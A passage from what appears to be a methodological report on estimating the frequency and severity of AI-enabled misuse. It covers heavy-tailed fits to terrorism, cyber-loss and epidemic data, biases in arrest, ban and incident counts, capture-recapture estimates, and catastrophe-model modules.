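No attack that counts as a single event under the original database's rules reached that size. The deadliest was probably Islamic State's massacre of captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, which killed between 1,100 and 1,700 people. Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 killed roughly 3,000, but the database treats an attack on one target in one place on one day as a separate event, and the assault took place over many days and in many villages. Under section two's convention for single incidents, it might count as one event on the scale of 9/11.

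If it does not count, the decade is some evidence against the power law, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attacks. At 2,000 attacks a year, the probability of a decade without such an event was 81% under the log-normal and 54% under the power law, which favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. At 10,000 a year, the probabilities were 36% and 6%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. There were several thousand deadly attacks a year in the middle of the decade, so the ratio is probably between these two. Another decade of data has therefore not settled which curve is right, even with thousands of events.

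*Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (Cui, Rohe and Zhang, 2013), one of several comments the journal published with the paper, tested the bootstrap on artificial data. Cui and colleagues generated samples of 1,000 events from three known distributions, ran Clauset and Woodard's code with the threshold either given or estimated, and counted how often the 90% intervals contained the true probability. In four of the six set-ups, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. One of those failures occurred because the code tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail. Cui and colleagues were also wary of the assumption that every attack is an independent draw from a single distribution that doesn't vary by place or time.

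In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard gave two reasons for preferring the power law. It was the only candidate curve with published explanations of how terrorism might produce it, and, as a simple curve, it was less likely than flexible ones to fit chance patterns in a small sample. They conceded that statisticians had no settled way to compare fits with different thresholds, since moving the threshold changes the amount of data. The second reason also applies to AI misuse, where samples are even smaller. The first is weaker there because the published explanations are still disputed and concern how terrorist groups behaved in the past.

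Clauset and Woodard declined to average their models into one number because an average would have hidden the disagreement. A ranking should likewise show the expected harm under at least two tail models, along with the threshold and the number of events above it. Readers should treat the intervals as the minimum uncertainty, because they leave out the possibility that the whole approach is wrong.

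### Cyber losses: two records, two conclusions

Researchers disagree about whether the average cyber loss is finite. Insurers care about this because a premium starts from the expected loss. The cyber-loss studies that Chen and Wang review find tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7, which imply an infinite mean, and *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) still lists cyber among the risks that researchers have modelled this way.

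Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, using Advisen's commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, taken from news reports, regulators and other public sources. Only 3,792 events had both a dollar loss and enough information about the company. The losses were very uneven. Malicious data breaches cost $25 million on average, but the median was about $0.5 million. Hill estimates implied infinite means across nearly all event types and business sectors, and the typical tail index was below 0.5.

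French police data suggest the opposite. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed 208,037 complaints made between July 2015 and April 2019 to the Gendarmerie, which covers rural and suburban France. Of these, 60,985 reported a financial loss, with a median of €522 and a maximum of about €8 million. The tail began at about €10,000 and had an index of 1.24 (range 1.21 to 1.26), so the mean would be finite but the variance would not. The paper concludes that cyber risk as a whole is insurable.

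Much of the difference comes from who lost the money. Most of the French complaints seem to be from individuals, and 87% of those with a loss were about fraud. An individual can lose little more than their savings and whatever they can borrow, while a large company can lose customer data and weeks of production and then face a series of lawsuits. Public sources are also more likely to report a company's loss when it is large. Chen and Wang cite a tail index of 0.65 from a study of detected frauds in firms. This is close to the other company figures, which suggests that the type of victim matters more than whether the crime is fraud or hacking.

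The fitting method explains some of the remaining difference. Dacorogna and colleagues obtained a tail index of 1.24 with their own algorithm, which fits the whole distribution at once. When they applied standard maximum likelihood to the losses above the same threshold, the index was 1.02, with a range from about 0.97 to 1.08, which does not rule out an infinite mean. They prefer their algorithm because the standard fit overstates the very largest losses in the data. With their fitted parameters, the average loss among those above €10,000 is about €52,000 using the algorithm and about €490,000 using maximum likelihood.

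For a ranking, the French figure is a reasonable starting point for AI-assisted fraud against individuals, and the Advisen figures are better suited to attacks on companies. Neither should be used for "cyber" as a whole. Both records contain few or no events in which one failure hits thousands of organisations at once, which are the events that worry insurers most. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) warns that historical data may be insufficient to estimate the tail of such systemic events, and builds separate stress scenarios for them.

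### Epidemic deaths

There is no useful record of deliberate pandemics, so evaluators sometimes use natural ones to estimate how bad a biological attack could become. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death alone accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths. They estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.62 and an infinite mean.

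An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb treat the true mean as finite. They stretch the scale of death tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, moves to infinity while ordinary epidemics hardly move. They then fit a generalized Pareto tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, this gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. On this estimate, the historical average is almost a third too low. The standard error of the shape parameter is large (0.52) because only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold.

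Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, also found a power-law tail in a second dataset, which covers epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. The tail exponent was 0.71, which would again give an infinite mean if nothing limited the size. Intensity is a different measure from a death toll, so the two exponents are not directly comparable, but both are well below 1.

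Corral disputes the power law. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020), he fitted a log-normal to Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and found that simulated log-normal data looked just like the real record. The power law held up only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Once he included smaller ones, the log-normal fitted significantly better. The fitted power-law index also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal. His longer paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), adds that the record is plainly incomplete, since it contains only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

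Corral's reply solves little of the evaluator's problem, even though a log-normal always has a finite mean. With his fitted parameters, the mean for epidemics above 1,000 deaths is about 26 million, five times the historical average. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020. The log-normal therefore needs an upper limit almost as much as the power law does, and the choice of curve matters less here than the evidence about how large an epidemic could become.

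### Upper bounds

Every kind of misuse has some physical limit on the harm it can do, and including that limit in the model makes any mean finite. A bomb can kill only the people within its reach, and a thief can take only what the victim owns or can borrow. Chen and Wang caution, however, that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. The next table shows why, using category B's expected deaths per year under four upper limits, with any attack that would have exceeded the limit counted at the limit.

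| Largest possible attack | Tail index 1.1 | Tail index 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 94 | 137 |
| 10,000 deaths | 120 | 219 |
| 1 million deaths | 157 | 452 |
| 8 billion deaths | 194 | 1,374 |

If the index is 1.1, B ranks just below category A with a limit of 1,000 deaths and above it with any of the higher limits. If the index is 0.9, B always ranks higher, but its expected harm varies tenfold with the limit. Analysts cannot estimate the limit from the record, because by assumption no event has come near it.

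The evaluator therefore has to justify a limit by how the harm occurs. For a truck bomb, engineers can estimate how many people a given quantity of explosive could kill in the most crowded plausible building, perhaps a few thousand. For theft from one company, the company's value is a rough ceiling. For a contagious pathogen, the world's population is a true limit but not a very helpful one, and a lower figure requires assumptions about transmission, vaccines and how people would respond. A low ceiling makes a category's estimates much more stable, but it does not make the category less important. The evaluator has to decide at the final ordering how to act when the mean depends mainly on an unknown ceiling.

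### Changing conditions, and AI

All these fits assume that future events will come from the same distribution as past ones. The evidence suggests that the frequency of events changes much more readily than their severity. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at around 8%. Marani and colleagues found a similar pattern in epidemics. One distribution of intensity fitted the whole period, but the number of epidemics a year varied so much that the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.75%. They also estimate that environmental change could raise the yearly probability of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades.

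This suggests a practical rule of estimating severity from the longest comparable record available, but frequency from recent years. AI is a reason to doubt the rule for severity too, because all of these datasets end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The terrorism data end in 2007, the French complaints in April 2019, the Advisen losses in 2020, and Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics with COVID-19. Clauset and Woodard list technology among the things that probably affect severity and change over time.

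AI could change the overall severity of attacks without changing how deadly each kind is. The 2.3% probability for chemical and biological weapons was low because few people used them. If AI made such attacks ten times as common and nothing else changed, the probability over forty years could rise to as much as 20%. The average attack across all weapons would also become deadlier, because more attacks would be of the kind with the heavier tail.

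AI could also make the tail heavier, for example by helping an attacker hit many companies at once where a human team would have managed one. This change would be very hard to detect. If category B's index fell from 1.1 to 1.05, its expected harm would nearly double, from 220 deaths a year to 420, but the median attack would only go from 18.8 deaths to 19.4. To distinguish the two indices with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need data on about 2,000 attacks, which would take a thousand years to collect at two attacks a year. If AI instead doubled the number of attacks, expected harm would rise by about the same amount, but the change would probably be apparent within a decade or so.

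AI could also make harms less severe. Faster vaccine development would shorten epidemics, and automated patching could stop malware before it spread far. Marani and colleagues estimate in a conference summary that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur on average in under 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine takes a year to develop and begin distributing. That figure extrapolates from a four-century record to an event far larger than any in it, and it would change if vaccines took three months.

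Past severities are best used to estimate the harm per successful attack without AI, which is one half of the marginal-risk calculation. An evaluator who reuses the historical tail index for the other half, the harm with AI, assumes that AI does not change the relative frequency of small and large attacks. That assumption may be reasonable for shootings, where the weapon and the crowd limit the death toll. It is much harder to defend for software attacks and engineered pathogens, where the number of victims depends on how far the harm spreads after the attacker has finished.

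## Reading arrests, disrupted plots, account bans and incident counts

For most kinds of AI misuse, the recent evidence on how often attacks occur consists of proxies: arrests, disrupted plots, banned accounts and reported incidents. These counts also depend on how much is detected, so they can fall while the threat grows.

### Three factors behind a count

A simple model separates the amount of misuse from the effort of finding it:

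count = attempts × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of attempts that authorities or platforms discover before those attempts succeed. The reporting rate is the share of those discoveries that reach the published count, for example when police announce an arrest. For crimes that have already succeeded, such as most reported fraud, the model starts from those crimes instead of attempts, and detection means that somebody recognised that a crime had occurred.

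In the following invented example, police announce every plot they detect, and AI both attracts new plotters and helps plotters hide.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 100 | 120 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 50% |
| Arrests (one per detected plot) | 70 | 60 |
| Undetected plots | 30 | 60 |

Arrests fall by 14% while undetected plots double. Most of the increase comes from the lower detection rate, which would have added 20 undetected plots on its own, compared with 6 from the extra plotters alone. With 120 plots, arrests fall whenever the detection rate drops below 58%.

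An evaluator who knows only the number of arrests can calculate the undetected plots for any assumed detection rate:

undetected plots = arrests × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

With 60 arrests, a detection rate of 80% implies 15 undetected plots, 50% implies 60, and 20% implies 240. The estimate becomes very sensitive to the detection rate when detection is poor, which is also when evaluators know least about that rate.

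Differences in detection and reporting can reverse a ranking between two misuse categories, again with invented numbers.

| | Bombings | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 100 | 150 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Reporting rate | 90% | 50% |
| Published count | 63 | 30 |
| Undetected plots | 30 | 90 |

Comparing two categories by their counts works only if their detection and reporting rates are similar. The published count for bombings is twice the count for poisonings, but three times as many poisoning plots as bombing plots go undetected. Following one category over time is easier, because its rates only have to stay constant. But AI may change those rates, since it may help people hide as well as help them attack.

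### What disrupted plots show about detection

Most terrorism databases record attacks that took place. The Global Terrorism Database includes failed attempts but leaves out plots that police stopped before an attempt, as Dahl (2011) notes in *The Plots that Failed*. Dahl used press reports, government statements and court records to compile 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders thwarted 128 of them. Another 15 were attempted but failed, and the plotters called off 9. The reason the other 24 failed is unclear from the sources.

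The 128 thwarted plots make up 73% of the list, but that is not a detection rate, because Dahl left out successful attacks. Kaplan (2012), *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, allows a rough estimate. It lists 35 jihadist plots against Americans from September 2001 to June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrests and 7 in attacks or attempts. That gives a detection rate of 80%, with a wide 95% range of roughly 64% to 90% because the list is so short. The true rate was probably lower, since the list omits plots that fizzled out unnoticed. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* also finds that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots, and concludes that AI safety evaluations may pay too little attention to whether a model helps plotters avoid detection.

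How the authorities found these plots matters for AI. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped uncover 66 of the 89 domestic plots in Dahl's thwarted group. Intercepted calls and internet monitoring helped uncover only 11. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, the suspects asked an electronics shop to copy a video of their weapons training, and an employee called the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group.

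A plotter who gets advice from a chatbot may not need to approach anyone who could inform on them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says the main difference between AI and older sources, such as bomb-making manuals and internet forums, is that a plotter can use AI to work through a plan repeatedly without exposing it to another person. If half of the 66 plots had gone undetected for this reason, Dahl would have counted 56 thwarted domestic plots instead of 89. The paper adds that plotters still have to acquire materials and build and deploy a weapon undetected, so there are still some chances to catch them.

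### How investigations create the cases they count

Undercover operations can also raise the count. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) quotes a newspaper account of a plot to bomb two synagogues and shoot down a military aircraft, in which a confidential informant posed as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist organisation and "became a critical member of the men's plot". The list of 35 plots includes planned bombings of a Dallas skyscraper and a courthouse in Springfield, Illinois, where undercover FBI agents supplied the fake bombs. Each case counts as one disrupted plot, even though some of the people caught this way might have found a real bomb-maker and others might never have gone beyond talk.

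Suppose that 20 of the 70 arrests in the first example came from stings on people who would otherwise have done nothing. Then there were only 80 real plots, of which police detected 50 and still missed 30, so the detection rate was 63% rather than 70%. Such stings make a category appear to have more plots and a higher detection rate than it really has. An evaluator can limit the problem by separately counting plots in which the suspects had chosen a target or obtained a weapon before they first met an agent.

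The timing of arrests also affects the count. Dahl's list peaks at 25 unsuccessful plots in 2003, when officials were anxious to move quickly and sometimes arrested groups still early in their planning. By the time of the Fort Dix case, the FBI was willing to watch a group for 15 months. Some of the peak may therefore reflect a policy of early arrest.

The number of prosecutions is even further from the number of plots. Kaplan started from a database of 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions, just over half of them motivated by jihadist ideas, and found only 26 jihadist cases linked to plans to attack Americans. (The other 9 plots came from a separate study.) Many defendants were accused of giving terrorist groups "material support", which can mean money, training or housing. In the Lackawanna case of 2002, officials announced they had broken up an al-Qaeda cell near Buffalo, New York. The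 men had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but Dahl reports they were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them.

### Estimating the plots nobody found

In *Terror Queues*, Kaplan estimates the number of undetected terror plots from the number of busy undercover agents, which an intelligence agency knows. The model borrows from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and treats plots as customers and agents as staff. New plots arrive at a steady average rate. Each one either leads to an attack or is infiltrated by a free agent, who then stays busy until the arrests.

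In the paper's main example, 100 plots begin each year and take a year on average to reach an attack. The agency has 30 agents. Each free agent finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year and then needs three months to complete the case. The numbers settle at 15 busy agents and 40 undetected plots:

- 15 free agents × 40 undetected plots × 0.1 = 60 plots detected a year
- 60 plots × a quarter of a year each = 15 busy agents
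- 100 new plots − 60 detected = 40 attacks a year

The number of busy agents varies by chance, and on average each two additional busy agents indicate one additional undetected plot.

The method needs a good estimate of how easily agents find plots, and it assumes that conditions have been stable for some time. Kaplan tested the second assumption by raising the arrival rate from 100 plots a year to 150 without telling the simulated agency. A year later there were about 64 undetected plots on average, but the agency's estimate was 56. Kaplan also added false leads, which keep agents busy with people who are not plotting anything. False leads have the same effect on the number of undetected plots as a lower detection rate.

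A fall in detectability, the change that GovAI worries about, causes a worse error. If AI halved the rate at which agents find plots, from 0.1 to 0.05, there would be about 52 undetected plots and 12 busy agents under Kaplan's equations. An agency unaware of the change would see three more idle agents and lower its estimate of undetected plots from 40 to about 38. In the model, it would soon notice the mistake because attacks would rise from 40 to 52 a year, but in a category with one attack every few decades, it might not notice for a very long time.

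The 2012 paper instead multiplies the number of plots per year by their average duration to get the number in progress at any moment. Kaplan could date 30 of the 35 plots, or 3.06 a year, and estimated an average duration of 270 days, or 0.74 years. That gives 2.26 plots in progress, or 2.64 after an adjustment for the five undated ones. This estimate covers only plots that later came to light, and it would also be misleading if AI sped up planning. If the average duration fell to 135 days, half as many plots would be in progress at any moment, but there would be just as many each year and police would have half as long to find each one.

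Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate lists. Biologists developed it to count animals, and analysts have since used it to estimate deaths in wars and the number of people in modern slavery. Suppose the police know of 60 plots and an intelligence agency knows of 40, with 20 on both lists. The police have found half of the agency's plots. If they have found half of all plots too, the total is 120:

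total = first list × second list / overlap = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different plots, so 40 remain unknown.

This works only if being on one list does not affect a plot's chance of being on the other. If the agencies share tips and the overlap rises to 30, the estimate falls to 80 plots, 10 of them unknown. If they avoid each other's cases and the overlap falls to 10, the estimate rises to 240. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide by a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, warns that two dependent lists are unlikely to give the correct value, but says that analysts with three or more lists can model the dependence. Analysts also have to match cases correctly across lists, and the population has to stay roughly the same while the lists are compiled.

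AI companies could try this with their lists of banned users if they had a lawful way to match people across services. If companies warned each other about users, their lists would overlap more and the estimate of the hidden population would be too low. More lists would not help count people whom no company can see, such as someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Banned accounts

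An account ban is useful evidence that a kind of misuse exists, because a company found something it considered a violation, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that misuse is. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, OpenAI said it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic described automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partners. If companies block related accounts together, a single investigation can produce many bans.

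People can also come back after a ban. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich calls for tests of AI systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". If every account is banned, ten people who each return five times produce 60 bans, more than fifty people with one account each.

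Some bans probably involve people who meant no harm. According to DW, the German broadcaster, someone who asks a chatbot how to make a bomb may get a rambling history of explosives or a permanent block, and several news organisations have asked such questions to test the safeguards. Ban counts also miss users whose individual requests look innocent. In Breaking Defense, Brobst urges AI companies to work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit activity even when conversations do not immediately violate the terms of use. If companies followed this advice, bans might rise sharply with no change in misuse.

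A company could estimate its detection rate by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no automated system had flagged. If they found 20 cases of misuse and the automated systems had caught 12, the detection rate would be about 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would be 39% to 78%. Finding enough cases of a rare kind of misuse to narrow that interval would take an enormous sample, so planted tests are more practical. Testers open accounts, behave like the attackers in question, and record how many of the accounts the company finds. Their results apply to real attackers only if the testers are about as careful and persistent, which is why Juelich's point about trained groups matters.

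A ban report would be far more useful for ranking if it also gave the number of separate people or groups involved, the number of conversations screened and any change in the rules since the last report. Without this information, an evaluator should not compare bans between companies or categories.

### Criminal cases in which someone used a chatbot

Court cases and police statements give more detail than bans because investigators can often recover what the suspect asked the AI. The number of such cases seems to be growing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a notable rise in incidents in which extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that these incidents include deadly attacks and several foiled plots, in countries such as the United States,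 Canada and Israel.

The number of these cases can rise even if AI makes no one more dangerous. If half of all adults use chatbots, about half of plotters will probably have used one too, just as most plotters today have used a search engine. Police have also learned to look for chat histories, so they now find AI use they would once have missed. The growth in cases is therefore evidence that plotters use AI, but it is little evidence of how much AI adds to the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which cites Broekaert and Webber's cases, similarly accepts that people used AI in operational planning but finds limited evidence that this improved the outcome of attacks.

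Researchers disagree about how widely terrorist groups have adopted AI. Juelich says others have significantly underestimated adoption, while a September 2025 analysis by David Wells, which Juelich cites, describes it as relatively slow. Both could be right about what they observed, since Juelich's findings concern one group that uses the major AI tools and Wells considers terrorists more generally.

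For each case, an evaluator should record what the chatbot supplied, whether the suspect could easily have found it elsewhere, and whether it changed what the suspect could do. A fair test would compare plotters who used AI with similarly skilled plotters who did not, counting how many in each group got as far as an attack and how many were caught by police. There are probably too few cases for that today, and plotters whom police never discovered are missing from both groups.

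### Incident databases

AI incident databases collect published reports of harm involving AI systems. In October 2025, the best known, the AI Incident Database, contained 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They compared its entries on self-driving cars with California's much more complete record. The state requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to state each year how far the cars have driven.

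Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, and it had none in more than half of the months. California recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and allowing for publication delays raised it only to 0.2. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into six phases, from no known incidents to widespread and uncontrolled harm. The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

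The raw number of incidents in the database was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. Deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adjusted for media attention with Google search data. Their adjusted series rises in March 2022, while the raw count does not surge until 2023. The earlier date depends on this adjustment, and popularity among programmers may be a poor guide to use by fraudsters.

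News coverage and databases can also reinforce each other. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed the finding to a "study". Such attention encourages journalists to write more stories about deepfakes, and those stories can become new database entries.

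The number of incidents also depends on where researchers search. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search hundreds of millions of news records and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker contained only 1,498 incidents in June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). Two-thirds of the RiskNet reports came from one commercial collection of Chinese news, so a ranking of countries by incidents would largely reflect which archives the researchers had obtained.

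Counting incidents also requires a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same event. RiskNet adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that needed only a chain of matches, but it merged more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". Even the strict rule overcounted, producing 476 incidents on a test set with 351 known ones. Coverage is also very uneven. Only one report covers each of 30% of the incidents, while the most heavily covered incident has 151.

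An incident count also gives a crude fake video the same weight as a fatal attack. Adding severity labels helps only a little. The model that labelled all the RiskNet incidents chose the correct risk level, out of four, in 54% of test cases. The MIT tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, from physical to environmental, but the ratings only put incidents in order. Multiplying "moderate" by a number of incidents does not give expected annual harm, because the scale does not define how many moderate incidents equal a severe one.

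The MIT tracker attributes 567 of its incidents, or 38%, to malicious actors. The tracker is useful for finding examples and noticing new methods of attack, but its counts can't show that malicious use causes 38% of AI harm, or that a misuse category with twice as many entries deserves twice the attention.

### Cybercrime as a test case

Cybercrime is one of the few fields of misuse where an evaluator can compare a proxy with an independent estimate of the harm. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) produced the estimate of about $500 billion a year mentioned in section one. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, they reviewed 27 estimates, ranging from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and built their own from sources that do not rely on victims coming forward. A US survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gave about $200 billion in direct losses. A UK government survey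 of businesses, also scaled up, gave another $200 billion in losses and response costs, such as repairing systems and paying lawyers. Spending on cyber defence added about $100 billion.

This estimate is thirty times the FBI's $16.6 billion for 2024, partly because the FBI figure covers mainly direct losses by people in the United States. The next table breaks down the gap, assuming, as Lukosiute and colleagues do, that losses are proportional to the size of the economy.

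| Source of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| The world economy is larger than the US economy | 3.8 |
| The global estimate includes defence spending | 1.25 |
| Unreported losses and response costs | 6.3 |
| All three multiplied | 30 |

Under-reporting therefore explains at most a sixfold difference. Scaled to the world, the FBI figure is $63 billion, or 16% of the $400 billion left in the global estimate after removing defence spending. That fits other evidence reasonably well. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said that complaints in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of victims, and the UK's National Crime Agency estimates that 14% of frauds are reported. The reported share of losses may be higher than the reported share of victims because people who lose more are probably more likely to complain. But the global estimate's 90% range is so wide that the reported share of losses could be anywhere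 from 8% to 79%, if the estimate's parts vary in proportion.

*‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) reports that Americans told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about $15.9 billion in scam losses in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. Reported losses in 2024 were therefore about $12.7 billion. The FTC estimates that real losses that year were close to $200 billion, which would mean that only about 6% were reported.

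The two baselines disagree. The FTC's estimate of scam losses in the United States alone is about as high as Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate for individuals worldwide. Scaled up to the world by the size of the economy, the FTC figure would imply about $760 billion a year. Baselines for fraud, the best-measured category of misuse, therefore differ nearly fourfold, and an evaluator should rank fraud under both figures.

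Arrests would be a particularly bad way to compare fraud with terrorism. A former head of the FBI complaint centre told Mendoza and colleagues that the FBI can investigate only about 10% to 12% of the complaints it receives. If victims report a tenth of crimes, the FBI investigates about 1% of the total. Police detected about 80% of the plots on Kaplan's list, so comparing investigations would understate fraud relative to terrorist plots by a factor of about 80.

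Even a good baseline will not show how much harm AI adds. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that a 0.2% increase in harm would add $1 billion a year, and a 2% increase would add $10 billion. Neither would be visible in data this uncertain, especially when reported losses can rise by 25% in a year. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. These are also proxies, but they track what criminals do with AI more closely.

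### What each proxy can support

| Proxy | What it can support | Likely bias | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests and prosecutions | A minimum number of cases; details of methods | Rises with police effort and stings; falls if AI helps people hide; includes cases with no attack plan | Compare with completed attacks and investigators' hours; separate out stings |
| Disrupted plots | How authorities find plots; a rough detection rate if the list includes completed attacks | Misses plots that nobody noticed; depends on how early police act | Apply one definition of a plot to every year; use three or more lists for capture-recapture |
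| Banned accounts | Proof that a kind of misuse occurs on a service | Counts accounts rather than people; changes with rules and staffing; misses open-weight models | Review a random sample of conversations; plant test accounts |
| Criminal cases involving chatbots | Examples of what suspects asked and received | Rises as ordinary AI use grows and as police search more chat histories | Compare with similar plotters who did not use AI |
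| AI incident databases | Examples and early signs of new methods | Follows news coverage, languages and archives; gives minor and severe events equal weight | Compare with mandatory reports; divide by a measure of use |
| Reported fraud and cyber losses | A minimum for direct losses; trends if reporting habits are stable | Misses most victims and indirect costs; may include money later recovered | Compare with victim surveys of the same country, year and type of loss |

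## Building a catastrophe model for a misuse category

Soon after Hurricane Andrew hit in 1992, modelling firms projected that it could cost insurers as much as $13 billion. Insurers who relied on their past claims did not believe the figure, according to a primer on catastrophe models in the minutes of the US state insurance regulators' association (NAIC, *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary*, 2025). The final cost was $15.5 billion. The modellers came close because they calculated the loss from the storm, the buildings in its path and the damage that wind does to them. An evaluator can break down the harm from a misuse category in the same way, but will have to estimate many of the components by judgement.

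### The modules and their counterparts

The NAIC divides a catastrophe model into four modules. The hazard module contains the event catalogue, which gives each simulated storm's strength, path and yearly rate, along with the wind speeds it would bring to each place. The exposure module lists the insured buildings, with their addresses, construction, values and policy terms. The vulnerability module contains damage functions, equations that turn a wind speed into expected damage for a given type of building. The financial module calculates what the insurer would pay.

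Suppose a storm in the catalogue brings gusts of 130 miles an hour to a house worth $400,000. If the damage function gives 25% for that type of house, the damage is $100,000, and with a $20,000 deductible the insurer pays $80,000. Stronger connections between the roof and the walls might cut the damage to 15%, and the payment to $40,000. The modeller adds up the payments for every insured building to get the loss from that storm, then does the same for every other storm. The result is an event loss table, which lists the rate and loss for each event, and the modeller calculates all the other results from it.

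*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) applied this structure to stolen and leaked personal data. The next table extends it to AI misuse.

| Module | Hurricane | AI misuse | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Storms with a strength, path and yearly rate | Attempts with an actor, a pathway and a yearly rate | Known plots, corrected for detection; expert judgement |
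| Exposure | Insured buildings and their values | People, computer systems or savings within the attacker's reach | Population data; software inventories |
| Vulnerability | Damage at each wind speed | Chance that an attempt succeeds, and how far the harm spreads | Red-team tests; models of worms and epidemics |
| Loss | Dollars, after deductibles and limits | Deaths and dollars, in separate columns | Past severities; medical and economic studies |

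Wheatley and colleagues split the last step in two, separating the damage (the number of personal records taken) from the loss (the resulting cost). The distinction matters because the cost per record falls steeply as breaches grow. In surveys, it averages $148 for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but press reports on breaches of more than 50 million records suggest $1 to $5. At $148 each, 50 million records would cost $7.4 billion, while the press figures imply $50 million to $250 million. A modeller who applied the average from small events to a very large one could overestimate the loss by a factor of 30 or more. In other categories the same method could underestimate the loss, for example if an epidemic filled the hospitals and a larger share of patients died.

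The exposure module can also supply an upper limit on the size of an event. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a tail index of about 0.35 for recent hacks, so the mean would be infinite without a limit. A hacker cannot take more records than the largest database holds, and the study capped a single breach at 10 billion records. With that cap, its forecast for US hacks in the last six months of 2018 had a median of 0.5 billion records and a mean of 1.6 billion. The mean still depends heavily on the cap. With the same tail index, a cap ten times higher would make the mean about 4.5 times as large.

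The vulnerability module is easier to test for cyber misuse than for hurricanes, because modellers can't create a storm to see how buildings hold up. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a company can stage an attack on its own systems at reasonable cost and without destroying them. In biology, testers can safely check only some of the steps, such as whether an AI model gives useful answers and whether a novice can follow them in harmless laboratory work. They have to simulate the spread of a new disease.

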